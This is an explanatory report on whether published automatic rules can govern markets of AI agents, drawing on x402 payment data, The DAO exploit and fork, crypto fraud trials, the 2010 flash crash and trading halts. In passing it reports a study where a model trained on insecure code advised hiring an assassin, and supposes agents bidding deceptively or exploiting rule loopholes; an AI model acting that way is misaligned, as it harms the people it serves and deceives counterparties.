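# Can published automatic rules govern an economy of AI agents?

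## What an agent economy is, and what governing it by automatic rules would mean

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model and plans and takes actions, such as making a purchase, with little step-by-step instruction. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the term both to a shopper who uses an agent and to a business whose agent deals with shoppers or their agents. An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which such agents transact with one another for different principals.

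Two AI agents can make a deal faster than a person can read it. One proposal is therefore to govern markets of AI agents by automatic rules, meaning published rules that software applies without a human decision in each case.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the dealings such rules would have to cover. Two people, call them Anna and Ben, each ask an AI assistant to book a holiday. Anna wants to be near the beach, while Ben cares more about public transport. Their assistants try to book the same hotel room for the same date through a third agent that handles the booking. Ben's assistant pays Anna's assistant for giving up the room, and Anna's assistant can later spend the money on a request that matters more to her.

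Two strangers at a hotel desk could make the same deal, but they almost never do, because finding each other and haggling would take more time and effort than the deal is worth to either of them. Economists call the time, effort and money spent on making a deal transaction costs, and Shahidi and colleagues see reducing them as the main economic promise of agents. Agents make it much easier to compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side has kept its word, so people can benefit from deals that were previously not worth the trouble.

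### Designed or emergent, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by their origin and their permeability. Somebody may design an agent economy, for instance to run experiments safely, or it may emerge as people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A market in which agents trade play money on a closed server is close to impermeable. If agents spend from their owners' bank accounts on ordinary shopping sites, the market is about as permeable as it can be.

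Tomašev and colleagues point out that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, since people want agents to obtain real things. The researchers are interested in partial seals, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on its exchange into ordinary money. But no single firm or government can set how permeable the whole economy is, because that depends on the choices of everyone who deploys or trades with an agent. The researchers expect that, by default, the agent economy will be highly permeable and nobody will have designed it. In practice, agents would simply join the markets that people already use.

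Both a market's origin and its permeability matter for automatic rules. The designer of a market can write the rules before trading starts and turn away any agent that does not accept them. In a market that emerged without a designer, the rules come after trading has begun, and traders can go elsewhere. A badly drafted rule can also do more harm in a permeable market, where it can affect people's savings, than in a sealed one, where only play money is lost.

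### How much agents buy today

AI agents still make only a very small share of purchases. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, which drew on *New York Times* reporting. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days in 2025. The 2026 agent orders equal about 0.05% of that 2025 total, and both figures cover only Stripe. The company's head of economic research called agent purchasing "a three-month-old technology".

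Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reports a looser figure for the whole United States. Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing arm, said that agents made less than 1% of purchases over those days. Oteh also said that the share could reach 10%, but this is a forecast and so isn't evidence of what agents do now.

One reason for the low volume is that the agents are not yet very good at shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba also reports that 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them.

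The figures reported for payments between programs are larger, but they need more careful reading. The best-known system is x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web resource, such as a single data query, in digital tokens that track the dollar. Payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers that no single party can secretly alter. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, up to June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. In 21% of the payments, the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money went round a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a service the team could name, and $20.3 million, the amount the team could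 not show to be manufactured.

A later count in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. With so little real trade between agents, there is little direct experience of governing it, so most of the evidence on automatic rules has to come from older automated systems and from experiments.

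### The parts of an automatic rule

Suppose Ben's assistant offers Anna's assistant $40 for the room, payable if the hotel confirms Ben's booking by six o'clock. Neither assistant has reason to trust the other, so Ben's puts the $40 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves assets when its coded conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who was using the term by 1996, gave the example of a vending machine, which releases the goods when the buyer puts in a coin, with no shopkeeper present. Despite its name, a smart contract is not necessarily legally enforceable.

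The $40 rule has four parts. The observation is the data the software reads, here a message from the hotel's booking system. The condition is the test the software applies to that data, here whether the booking is in Ben's name and the message arrived by six. The consequence follows automatically, and the money goes to Anna's assistant if the condition is met or back to Ben's if it isn't. The amendment procedure sets out who may change the rule and how. People tend to forget this part, and many smart contracts lack it, because nobody can change the program once it is running unless its programmers provided a way.

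An automatic rule does not need a blockchain. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba describes, lets an agent pay by card within limits set by the customer, who can presumably change them at any time. A shopping platform could also run the hotel rule on its own servers, but Anna and Ben would then have to trust the platform, which could rewrite the rule overnight.

Wherever the software runs, it can read a message about the room but cannot check the room itself. If the hotel has sold the same bed twice, the software still pays Anna's assistant on time, even though Ben doesn't get the room.

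### Three kinds of transparency

Advocates of published rules often promise transparency, which can mean three different things. A rule is readable if anyone can look it up and work out what it will do in a given case. A record of actions is readable if anyone can check afterwards what each agent did and when. An agent's reasons are readable if someone can establish what it was trying to achieve. A public blockchain comes close to making the rules and the record readable, but it does not reveal the agents' reasons.

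All 136.7 million x402 payments are open to inspection, and the payment rules are public too, but the record doesn't show who controls a payment or why it was made. Ling and colleagues had to infer this from how the wallets were funded, which is ambiguous evidence. A company that honestly tops up its customers' agents from one account leaves the same pattern as a fraudster who funds many fake buyers. Investigators of rigged markets also look for machine-like timing and identical small sums, but honest agents' payments have these features too.

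Identifying owners more reliably would close only part of that gap. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the agents' own goals are opaque, because training shapes them in ways that even the developers cannot work out from the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model. "We cannot be sure what they are optimizing," they write. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and the model also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. A complete log of that conversation would contain the advice but no explanation of it. If the model were asked for its reasons, its answer would also need checking.

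Some rules, such as a spending limit, work whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Others depend on the agent's purpose, which its conduct may not reveal. Suppose Anna never wanted the hotel room, and her assistant bid for it only to be paid for withdrawing. The bid, the withdrawal and the payment would look exactly the same as if she had wanted the room. A rule based only on conduct must either allow this scheme or penalise honest bidders who withdraw.

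### The case for automatic rules

The strongest argument for automatic rules is speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so Tomašev and colleagues conclude that people will often be unable to supervise them in real time and that safeguards must be in place beforehand. They would also add automated overseers that pass hard cases up to human experts. Cost is another argument for automatic rules. Jin and colleagues note that a standard online card payment in the US carries a flat fee of about 30 cents, six times the average x402 payment. A human referee would cost far more than that, so the realistic choice for a five-cent dispute is between an automatic rule and no rule.

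Automatic rules are also attractive because they are predictable. Ben's assistant can read the rule before committing the $40 and work out what will happen in either case. The software applies the same test to a bank as to a student, and it cannot be bribed. Strangers can also deal with each other without a referee they both trust, as long as they trust the program and the data it reads.

However, applying the same rules to every agent does not produce equal results. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, an advantage that a neutral rule does not remove. Partly for this reason, they propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget.

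### The case against

Nobody can write down every contingency in advance. Economists have long studied this problem in contracts between people, and Hadfield and Koh see the same incompleteness in the instructions people give AI systems. Human business partners fill the gaps with shared norms about what is fair or usual. Whether agents can learn to do this is an open research question, and a smart contract has no such norms to fill its gaps. Shahidi and colleagues similarly argue that principals cannot specify every odd case an agent may meet. People who write rules face the same problem, and it is harder for them because their rules bind strangers.

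Publishing the rules also lets cheats see exactly what to aim for. The number of x402 payments became a public measure of success, and Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $355,583 in network fees, which the companies that relay the payments cover anyway. Cheats can probe secret rules too, and secrecy would remove the predictability that made automatic rules attractive. Still, agents can search for loopholes faster and more cheaply than people can, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the owners of the best agents to gain most from this. Programming faults are a further problem. When Jin and colleagues sorted 377 problems that developers had reported in agent payment and identity projects, missing security controls were the most common kind.

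A judge can refuse to apply a rule that would produce an absurd result. An automatic rule takes effect regardless, unless a person has the power to override it by setting aside its result. An override restores human judgment, but it also restores the need for a trusted referee, which the rule was supposed to remove, along with delay and possible favouritism. Much of the disagreement over automatic rules is about this trade-off, which more careful coding does not remove.

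Responsibility may be the hardest problem. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible sources of an agent's misconduct:

- a fault in the underlying model
- a fault in the software around the model
- bad data in the request
- a malicious user
- an attack by another agent
- misbehaviour that arises only from the interaction of several agents
- a defective safeguard

Different people are responsible for different items on that list, and there may be no particular person responsible for what happens when several agents interact. An accountability gap is a harm that no identifiable person or firm can be made to explain, pay for or correct.

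One remedy would be to register every agent to a person or firm that is liable for whatever the agent does. Hadfield and Koh doubt that this fits existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and which limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. The limits of that authority are unclear when the instruction is to go and make a million dollars. Their other option is to give agents legal personality, as the law did with companies, but then an agent would need assets of its own for a court to seize. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities registered under one blockchain standard, but these link an agent only to a blockchain address, where a court cannot send a summons.

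### Four questions to ask of any automatic rule

How much these objections weigh depends on the particular rule, and four questions bring that out. The hotel deal gives one set of answers.

1. What can the rule observe? It has a message from the booking system. It has no data on the state of the room or on the motives of Anna's assistant.
2. What can it enforce? It can release or return the $40, because the money is already inside the program. It cannot make the hotel find Ben another bed.
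3. Who can change or overrule it? Perhaps nobody can, or perhaps the platform or a court. The answer is worth little if the harm spreads faster than that person or body can act.
4. Who answers for harm? If Ben has nowhere to sleep, the candidates include the hotel, the developers of the assistants and the author of the smart contract. Ben is on the list as well, since he gave the instruction.

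## The DAO, 2016: a fund run by code, and the decision to overrule it

The DAO was an investment fund made up of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain then less than a year old. It had no managers, staff or office. Its name is short for decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose members run it by voting through software. Its investors were people, not AI agents, but automatic rules controlled their money.

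### How the fund worked

Christoph Jentzsch of Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote most of the code and published it. For 28 days from 30 April 2016, anyone could buy the fund's tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, without giving a name. The price started at one ether for 100 tokens. By 21 May, more than 11,000 investors had put in ether worth over $150 million. The fund ended up with about 11.5 million ether, close to 14% of all ether in existence.

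Tokens gave their holders votes on how to spend the money. A contractor who wanted funding submitted a proposal, and volunteers called curators checked who the contractor was and whether the project was legal before adding the contractor's payment address to an approved list. Token holders then had at least two weeks to vote. A proposal needed a majority of the votes cast and a quorum of at least 20% of the tokens, or more if it asked for a large sum. If it passed, the contract could pay the money with no further approval. A holder who disliked the fund's direction could leave by splitting off into a new "child" fund and taking a proportional share of the ether.

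The fund's website explained these rules in English, but under its terms the explanations were for educational purposes only, and the code controlled wherever the two disagreed. Most buyers therefore agreed to be bound by code they could not read.

Even people who could read the code did not work out everything it would do. In May researchers published a list of weaknesses and advised investors not to fund any projects until these were dealt with. On 9 June the programmer Peter Vessenes blogged about a fault in the way Ethereum contracts of this kind made payments. By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes, which still needed the members' approval, and on 17 June somebody exploited the fault.

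### Paying before updating the balance

Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, 10 of which belong to Clara, and she asks to withdraw her share. The fund's contract looks up her balance, pays her that amount and then sets her balance to zero. The order of the last two steps matters because on Ethereum the recipient of a payment can be a program, and the payment starts that program running before the contract moves on. Clara has written a program that responds to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The contract has not yet set her balance to zero, so it finds a balance of 10 and pays her again.

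| Request | Balance on record | Paid to Clara so far | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

The contract sets Clara's balance to zero only after her program stops requesting money, and it does so four times, once for each request. If her share is *d* and her program makes *n* requests, she receives *n* × *d*, limited by the money in the fund and the computing allowed in one transaction. If the contract had set her balance to zero before paying, the second request would have paid her nothing.

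The real attack was more roundabout, since the ether went into a child fund and a separate reward payment triggered each repeat request, but the bookkeeping fault was the same. On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, worth about $50 million at the time. The software ran exactly as written. It had access to the recorded balance but never compared the total paid out with what the holder had put in.

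The child fund's code, the same as its parent's, locked the ether there for 28 days. Meanwhile Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteers who used the same fault to drain the remaining ether before other thieves could, so the rescue looked much like the theft on the ledger.

### Leave it, freeze it or rewrite the ledger

Ethereum's users had a few weeks to choose among three options. They could do nothing and let the attacker keep the ether, freeze the ether where it was, or rewrite the ledger to return it to the investors.

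The developers tried the freeze first. It required miners, who then assembled new blocks of transactions, to refuse any transaction that would take ether out of The DAO or its child funds. In late June researchers pointed out that an attacker could flood the miners with transactions that took a lot of computing to check and that they would then refuse, leaving them unpaid for the work. The developers dropped the plan.

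The remaining option was a rewrite. The developers prepared a version of the Ethereum software that, at a specified block, would move The DAO's ether into a new contract used only to refund token holders. The old software would reject that block, so computers running the two versions could no longer share a ledger. Programmers call such a change a hard fork. This fork left the attacker's transactions in the ledger and changed the balances by overriding the existing rules.

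No published rule specified who could approve the fork. On 15 July the team behind the most widely used Ethereum software announced that an informal online poll would determine whether the fork was switched on by default. The poll weighted each vote by the amount of ether the voter held. When the poll was counted a day later, holders of about 4.5 million ether had voted, 5.5% of the 82 million in existence. About 87% of the ether voted was in favour, and a single address supplied roughly a quarter of the votes for the fork. By comparison, The DAO's own code required a turnout of at least 20% of tokens to fund even a small project.

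The poll did not bind anyone. Miners, currency exchanges and other operators each chose which version to run, though those who updated the software without changing the default setting had in effect accepted it. Most accepted the fork, which took effect on 20 July.

A minority kept running the old software, and their ledger continues as Ethereum Classic, where the drain was never reversed. Anyone who held ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains. The minority objected that a ledger is worth little if a majority can edit it whenever enough money is at stake, and that the next request to edit it might come from a government. They also complained of a conflict of interest, because The DAO held so much of all ether that many of the people who chose the refund stood to receive it.

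### Was the code the agreement?

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used the phrase "code is law" in 1999 to argue that software constrains what people can do online, much as law does. Blockchain users came to use it to mean that whatever the code permits is legitimate.

The DAO's terms gave that view unusually strong support. Everyone who bought tokens had accepted the code as binding and could read it, and the warnings were public. A person claiming to be the attacker made this argument in an open letter the day after the drain, though nobody established who wrote it. A more principled reason to leave the result alone was that the fund had attracted investors by promising that they would not have to trust a manager or a judge, and an override would break that promise.

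The other side regarded the code as a faulty attempt to write the agreement down. The website described leaving as taking out one's own share, and it is hard to imagine an investor agreeing that the first person to leave could take everyone else's. Courts sometimes correct written contracts that misstate what both sides intended. Besides, the clause giving the code priority was itself an English sentence on a website. Any legal force it had came from ordinary contract law, which also has doctrines of mistake and fraud.

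The second view seems more convincing for this fault, because nobody had chosen to let holders withdraw the same share repeatedly. It would be less convincing if a contract's programmers had deliberately written a loose rule and then regretted it. The second view also leaves open who should decide that the code is wrong. Many of the people who decided to refund the investors had a stake in the outcome.

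### Who was responsible, according to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated whether anyone should have registered The DAO's tokens before selling them. In its report of 25 July 2017, the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, the same legal category as shares, and warned that "virtual" organisations must follow federal securities law when they sell securities (SEC, 2017).

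Under US law an investment is a security if people put in money and expect a profit from the efforts of others. The SEC found that The DAO met this test because investors had relied on Slock.it, its founders and the curators Slock.it had picked. The DAO's supporters could argue that token holders ran the fund themselves by voting. But holders could vote only on proposals that the curators had let through, and thousands of scattered people using pseudonyms could hardly act together to control the fund.

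The SEC also treated The DAO itself as an issuer of securities, which gave an unincorporated organisation with no employees a duty to register. In its report, the commission identified who had been running the supposedly leaderless fund, but it chose not to bring charges. It did not address liability for the faulty code. Investors recovered their ether because Ethereum's users changed the ledger, without any person or firm having to compensate them.

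### Can following the code be a crime?

The DAO's attacker never stood trial, so no criminal court had to decide whether using the code as written was theft. Two later prosecutions in New York raised a similar question.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how he traded with himself to drive up the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow other users' money, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. The software valued his collateral at the inflated price and could not detect that the buyer and the seller were the same person.

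Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but a jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). He ruled that prosecutors had brought those two charges in the wrong district.

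The wire fraud ruling is the more important one for automatic rules. Wire fraud requires deception, and the judge found no false statement to Mango Markets. The platform had no terms of service and did not require users to promise repayment. In his view, pressing a button labeled "borrow" was not a promise. The platform had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

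However, the judge did not accept that everything the code allows is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Eisenberg's alleged manipulation also involved trades on other platforms. The court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market, and Mango's code was no defence. A platform's design can affect what its users may expect of each other, but it cannot permit them to distort prices elsewhere.

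Prosecutors appealed. In a brief of 22 December 2025, which DL News quotes, they argue that borrowing ordinarily means intending to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, since nobody thinks an applicant may cheat a bank just because a computer makes the decision. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

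The other prosecution concerned Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT. Their targets were sandwich bots, programs that look for a large pending purchase, buy the same token first to push up its price, and sell as soon as the purchase has gone through. The original buyer pays more and the bot keeps the difference. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, sets out how the brothers turned this against the bots in April 2023:

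1. They placed eight bait transactions, and the bots put together trades to exploit them.
2. A specialised builder arranged the trades into a block and passed it to a relay, a go-between that keeps a block's contents hidden until a validator, the operator who adds the block to the ledger, has signed a summary of it. The signature is supposed to commit the validator to that block.
3. The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
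4. The brothers could now see the bots' trades, and they swapped in transactions of their own. The bots had already committed their money to the bait.

The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in dollar-linked tokens for $8.25 worth of a joke currency called Shiba Inu.

Both sides presented the trial as a test of whether code is law, according to the crypto news site Blockworks. Prosecutors called the scheme a bait and switch, while the defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jurors could not agree in three days of deliberation (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

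On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. Unlike Eisenberg, they had sent false data. But fraud requires a false statement that matters to the recipient's decision, and Clarke found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. Chowdhary also quotes her describing Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use". She conceded that the scheme might have gone against the spirit of the relay system.

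Her ruling was too narrow to count as a victory for "code is law". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying the court was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws the brothers had not been charged under. She also noted the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against them. Both acquittals came from trial judges, whose reasoning does not bind other courts.

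Still, under the two rulings, fraud law may offer the least protection to automatic rules that check the least, which are also the easiest to exploit. A clerk who received the brothers' form might have assumed that the fields were in order and could then have claimed to be deceived, but that claim isn't available when software ignores the fields.

Both judges noted that there were no written terms, so adding them could help. A platform could state in plain English that users must repay loans or must not falsify data, and a court would then have something to apply besides the code. Under The DAO's terms, by contrast, the code overrode the English wherever the two conflicted.

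### The missing rule about overruling

The DAO's members could amend its rules by voting to move the fund to new code, and the proposed fixes were awaiting their approval when the attacker struck. This procedure was too slow to fix a fault that was already public, and it gave members no power over ether that had left the fund.

The people who ran Ethereum's software had that power all along, because the ledger is whatever enough of them agree to run. Prosecutors in the Eisenberg case stressed that people could also change or pause Mango Markets, and did so after he took the money. Yet neither The DAO's terms nor Ethereum's published rules set out who could reverse a payment, on what grounds or by what majority. So Ethereum's developers had to improvise a procedure while millions of dollars were at stake, and the people who lost the argument had no recourse except to keep running the old chain.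 Stock exchanges also sometimes cancel completed trades, and AgentCity, a recent proposal for AI agents, would appoint a human override panel in advance.

They also had time, but only because The DAO's code happened to lock the stolen ether for 28 days. The Peraire-Bueno brothers' exploit, by comparison, took 12 seconds. If The DAO's attacker had been able to sell the ether at once, some of it would have gone to honest buyers, and a refund would have come at their expense.

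## The flash crash of 2010 and the automatic trading halts that followed

Stock markets ran on automatic rules long before The DAO, and by 2010 they had a way to pause trading and a procedure for cancelling trades afterwards, both of which the fund lacked. US exchanges used both on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, share indices fell by 9%, wiping out more than a trillion dollars within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* Most prices recovered almost as quickly, and the episode became known as the flash crash.

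The standard account of the crash is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The report was released on 30 September 2010 and is included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length and add their own study of trading in the futures contract where the crash began.

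### A sell order with no price limit

At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was completed.

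Trading volume is a poor measure of how many contracts people want to own. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 2,700 contracts after a minute in which 30,000 change hands. If trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program will sell 5,400 in the next minute, even though no new investor has arrived.

Something like this happened on 6 May. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and found 16 of this type. These 16 had handled about a third of all E-mini trading over the previous three days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries held at most another 1,500, so the usual intermediaries could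 absorb only a small fraction of the order.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The joint report calls this a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini had lost 5% in four and a half minutes.

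### Five seconds in Chicago

At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had written the rule to deal with stop orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If the exchange's software found that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent, it paused trading before the chain could run.

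During the five-second pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. That is plenty of time for a trading program to revise its orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had been before the drop. The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but one episode can't prove it, since buyers might have returned anyway.

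The pause covered only futures. Shares traded on many competing exchanges, with no common rule for pausing a single stock. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading on its own system, but orders could still go elsewhere. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their programs to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each limit was prudent for the firm that set it, but together they removed buyers when sellers needed them.

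Some sell orders therefore reached stub quotes, which are offers to trade at absurd prices such as one cent. Market makers, the dealers required to keep quoting prices, posted them to meet that requirement without expecting to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' stop orders.

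### Cancelling 20,000 trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel those trades. Their rules already allowed them to undo "clearly erroneous" trades, whereas Ethereum's users had to invent a power to override the market. But the exchanges and FINRA chose the 60% threshold after the crash. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled and a sale at $17 stood.

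The cancellations also hurt some people who had bought during the panic. If a trader bought a share at $15 and resold it at $30, cancelling only the purchase would leave the trader still owing the share to the next buyer. Many firms told the regulators that the cancellation process had not been transparent. The joint report warned that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed. Exchanges later published numerical thresholds for cancelling trades, so traders could work out in advance which trades were likely to be cancelled.

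### Disagreement over the cause

The joint report's explanation begins with the sell program and an already unsettled market. In the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. That usual behaviour did little to steady prices, because over a few seconds they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further.

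These two accounts are not fully independent, because the joint report relied partly on an early version of the study, whose authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The study measures how holdings and prices moved together, which does not establish whether either caused the other.

Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival findings. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, so it did not push the price down in the way the regulators described. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argued that the usual trading link between E-minis and a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal order flow hours before the crash.

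In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. How much his orders contributed is still disputed. A trading halt does not depend on knowing the cause of a crash, because the price triggers it in the same way whether the seller is careless, dishonest or frightened.

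### The rules adopted afterwards

US regulators first introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010, then replaced them from April 2013 with Limit Up-Limit Down. This system sets a price band for each stock, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. The centre of the band is the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5% above and below that average during most of the day, and it is wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.

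For a large company's stock with a five-minute average of $50, the calculation is:

- lower limit: $50 × 0.95 = $47.50
- upper limit: $50 × 1.05 = $52.50

If a program offers the stock at $46, nobody can buy it at that price. If the lowest offer across all exchanges is $47.50, buyers have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price. If they don't, the stock's home exchange pauses trading everywhere for at least five minutes and then holds an auction.

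The band moves with the average, so a stock can lose 20% over an afternoon without reaching its lower limit. The rule measures only how fast the price is moving, so a newly revealed fraud and a typing error produce the same pause if they move the price equally quickly.

Regulators also tightened the circuit breakers that halt the whole market. In 2010 these required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall after 2:30 pm would not have stopped trading. The present rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 pm, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic.

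Publishing a threshold can change how people trade. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that stopped trading first at a 5% fall and then for the rest of the day at 7%. Investors who saw prices nearing 7% had a reason to sell before they were locked in. The halts closed the market on two of the first four trading days they were in force, and the authorities then suspended them. The two thresholds were probably also too close together.

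A third reform applies before an order reaches an exchange. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to US markets have had to run automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker must control the checks itself, even if the order comes from a client's program, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The first major enforcement case involved Knight Capital, a large broker. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update caused Knight's system to send millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards. The rule had not prevented the accident, but it had made Knight responsible for preventing it, so it was easy to identify who was accountable. A similar duty might suit AI agents, provided their orders pass through a firm as easy to identify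 as a broker.

### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

Price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. The SEC later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like stocks.

A fund that owns 500 stocks normally costs about as much as the stocks. If the fund becomes cheaper, dealers buy it and sell the stocks, which pushes the two prices back together. That morning many stocks opened late or were in a pause, so dealers could not value the funds' stocks reliably or sell them. Many dealers stopped bidding for the funds, whose prices then fell far enough to set off pauses of their own. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell by 26%, while the index was down by only about 5%.

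Some pauses even interrupted the recovery, because a fund rising quickly back towards a sensible price could hit its upper limit. The software applied the rule correctly each time. The rule was flawed because it treated every security separately, although the price of one depended on being able to trade the others.

Investors who had sold at the bottom were also less likely than in 2010 to have their trades cancelled, because exchanges by then generally let a trade stand if it took place inside the published band. This made the outcome more predictable, but an investor could take a large loss at a price the rule allowed. The exchanges later changed the reopening procedure. Other exchanges must now wait for the home exchange's auction, which can run longer if buyers are scarce.

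### Winners who lost their positions

Cryptocurrency markets run day and night with no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Within a day, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass.

Many of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts in which one trader's gain is another's loss. Suppose David bets that a coin priced at $100 will rise and deposits $10 to cover losses, while Emma bets that it will fall. David's deposit would be gone at $90, so the exchange tries to sell his position before the price falls that far. In a crash, it may not find a buyer until the price reaches $80, when David owes $20 but has only his $10 deposit to cover it.

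An exchange normally covers the missing $10 from an insurance fund. If the fund runs short, the exchange can use a published rule called auto-deleveraging. Under this rule, the exchange closes Emma's winning position against David's at $90, so she receives $10 instead of the $20 she would have received at the market price. Exchanges usually choose which winning positions to close by ranking traders on their profits and borrowing.

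Several exchanges did this on 10 October, and the rule worked as designed. It kept the exchanges solvent, which also protected other customers' money. But Emma may have owned the coin and taken the bet to insure herself against a fall. In that case, the rule cancelled her insurance in the middle of the crash.

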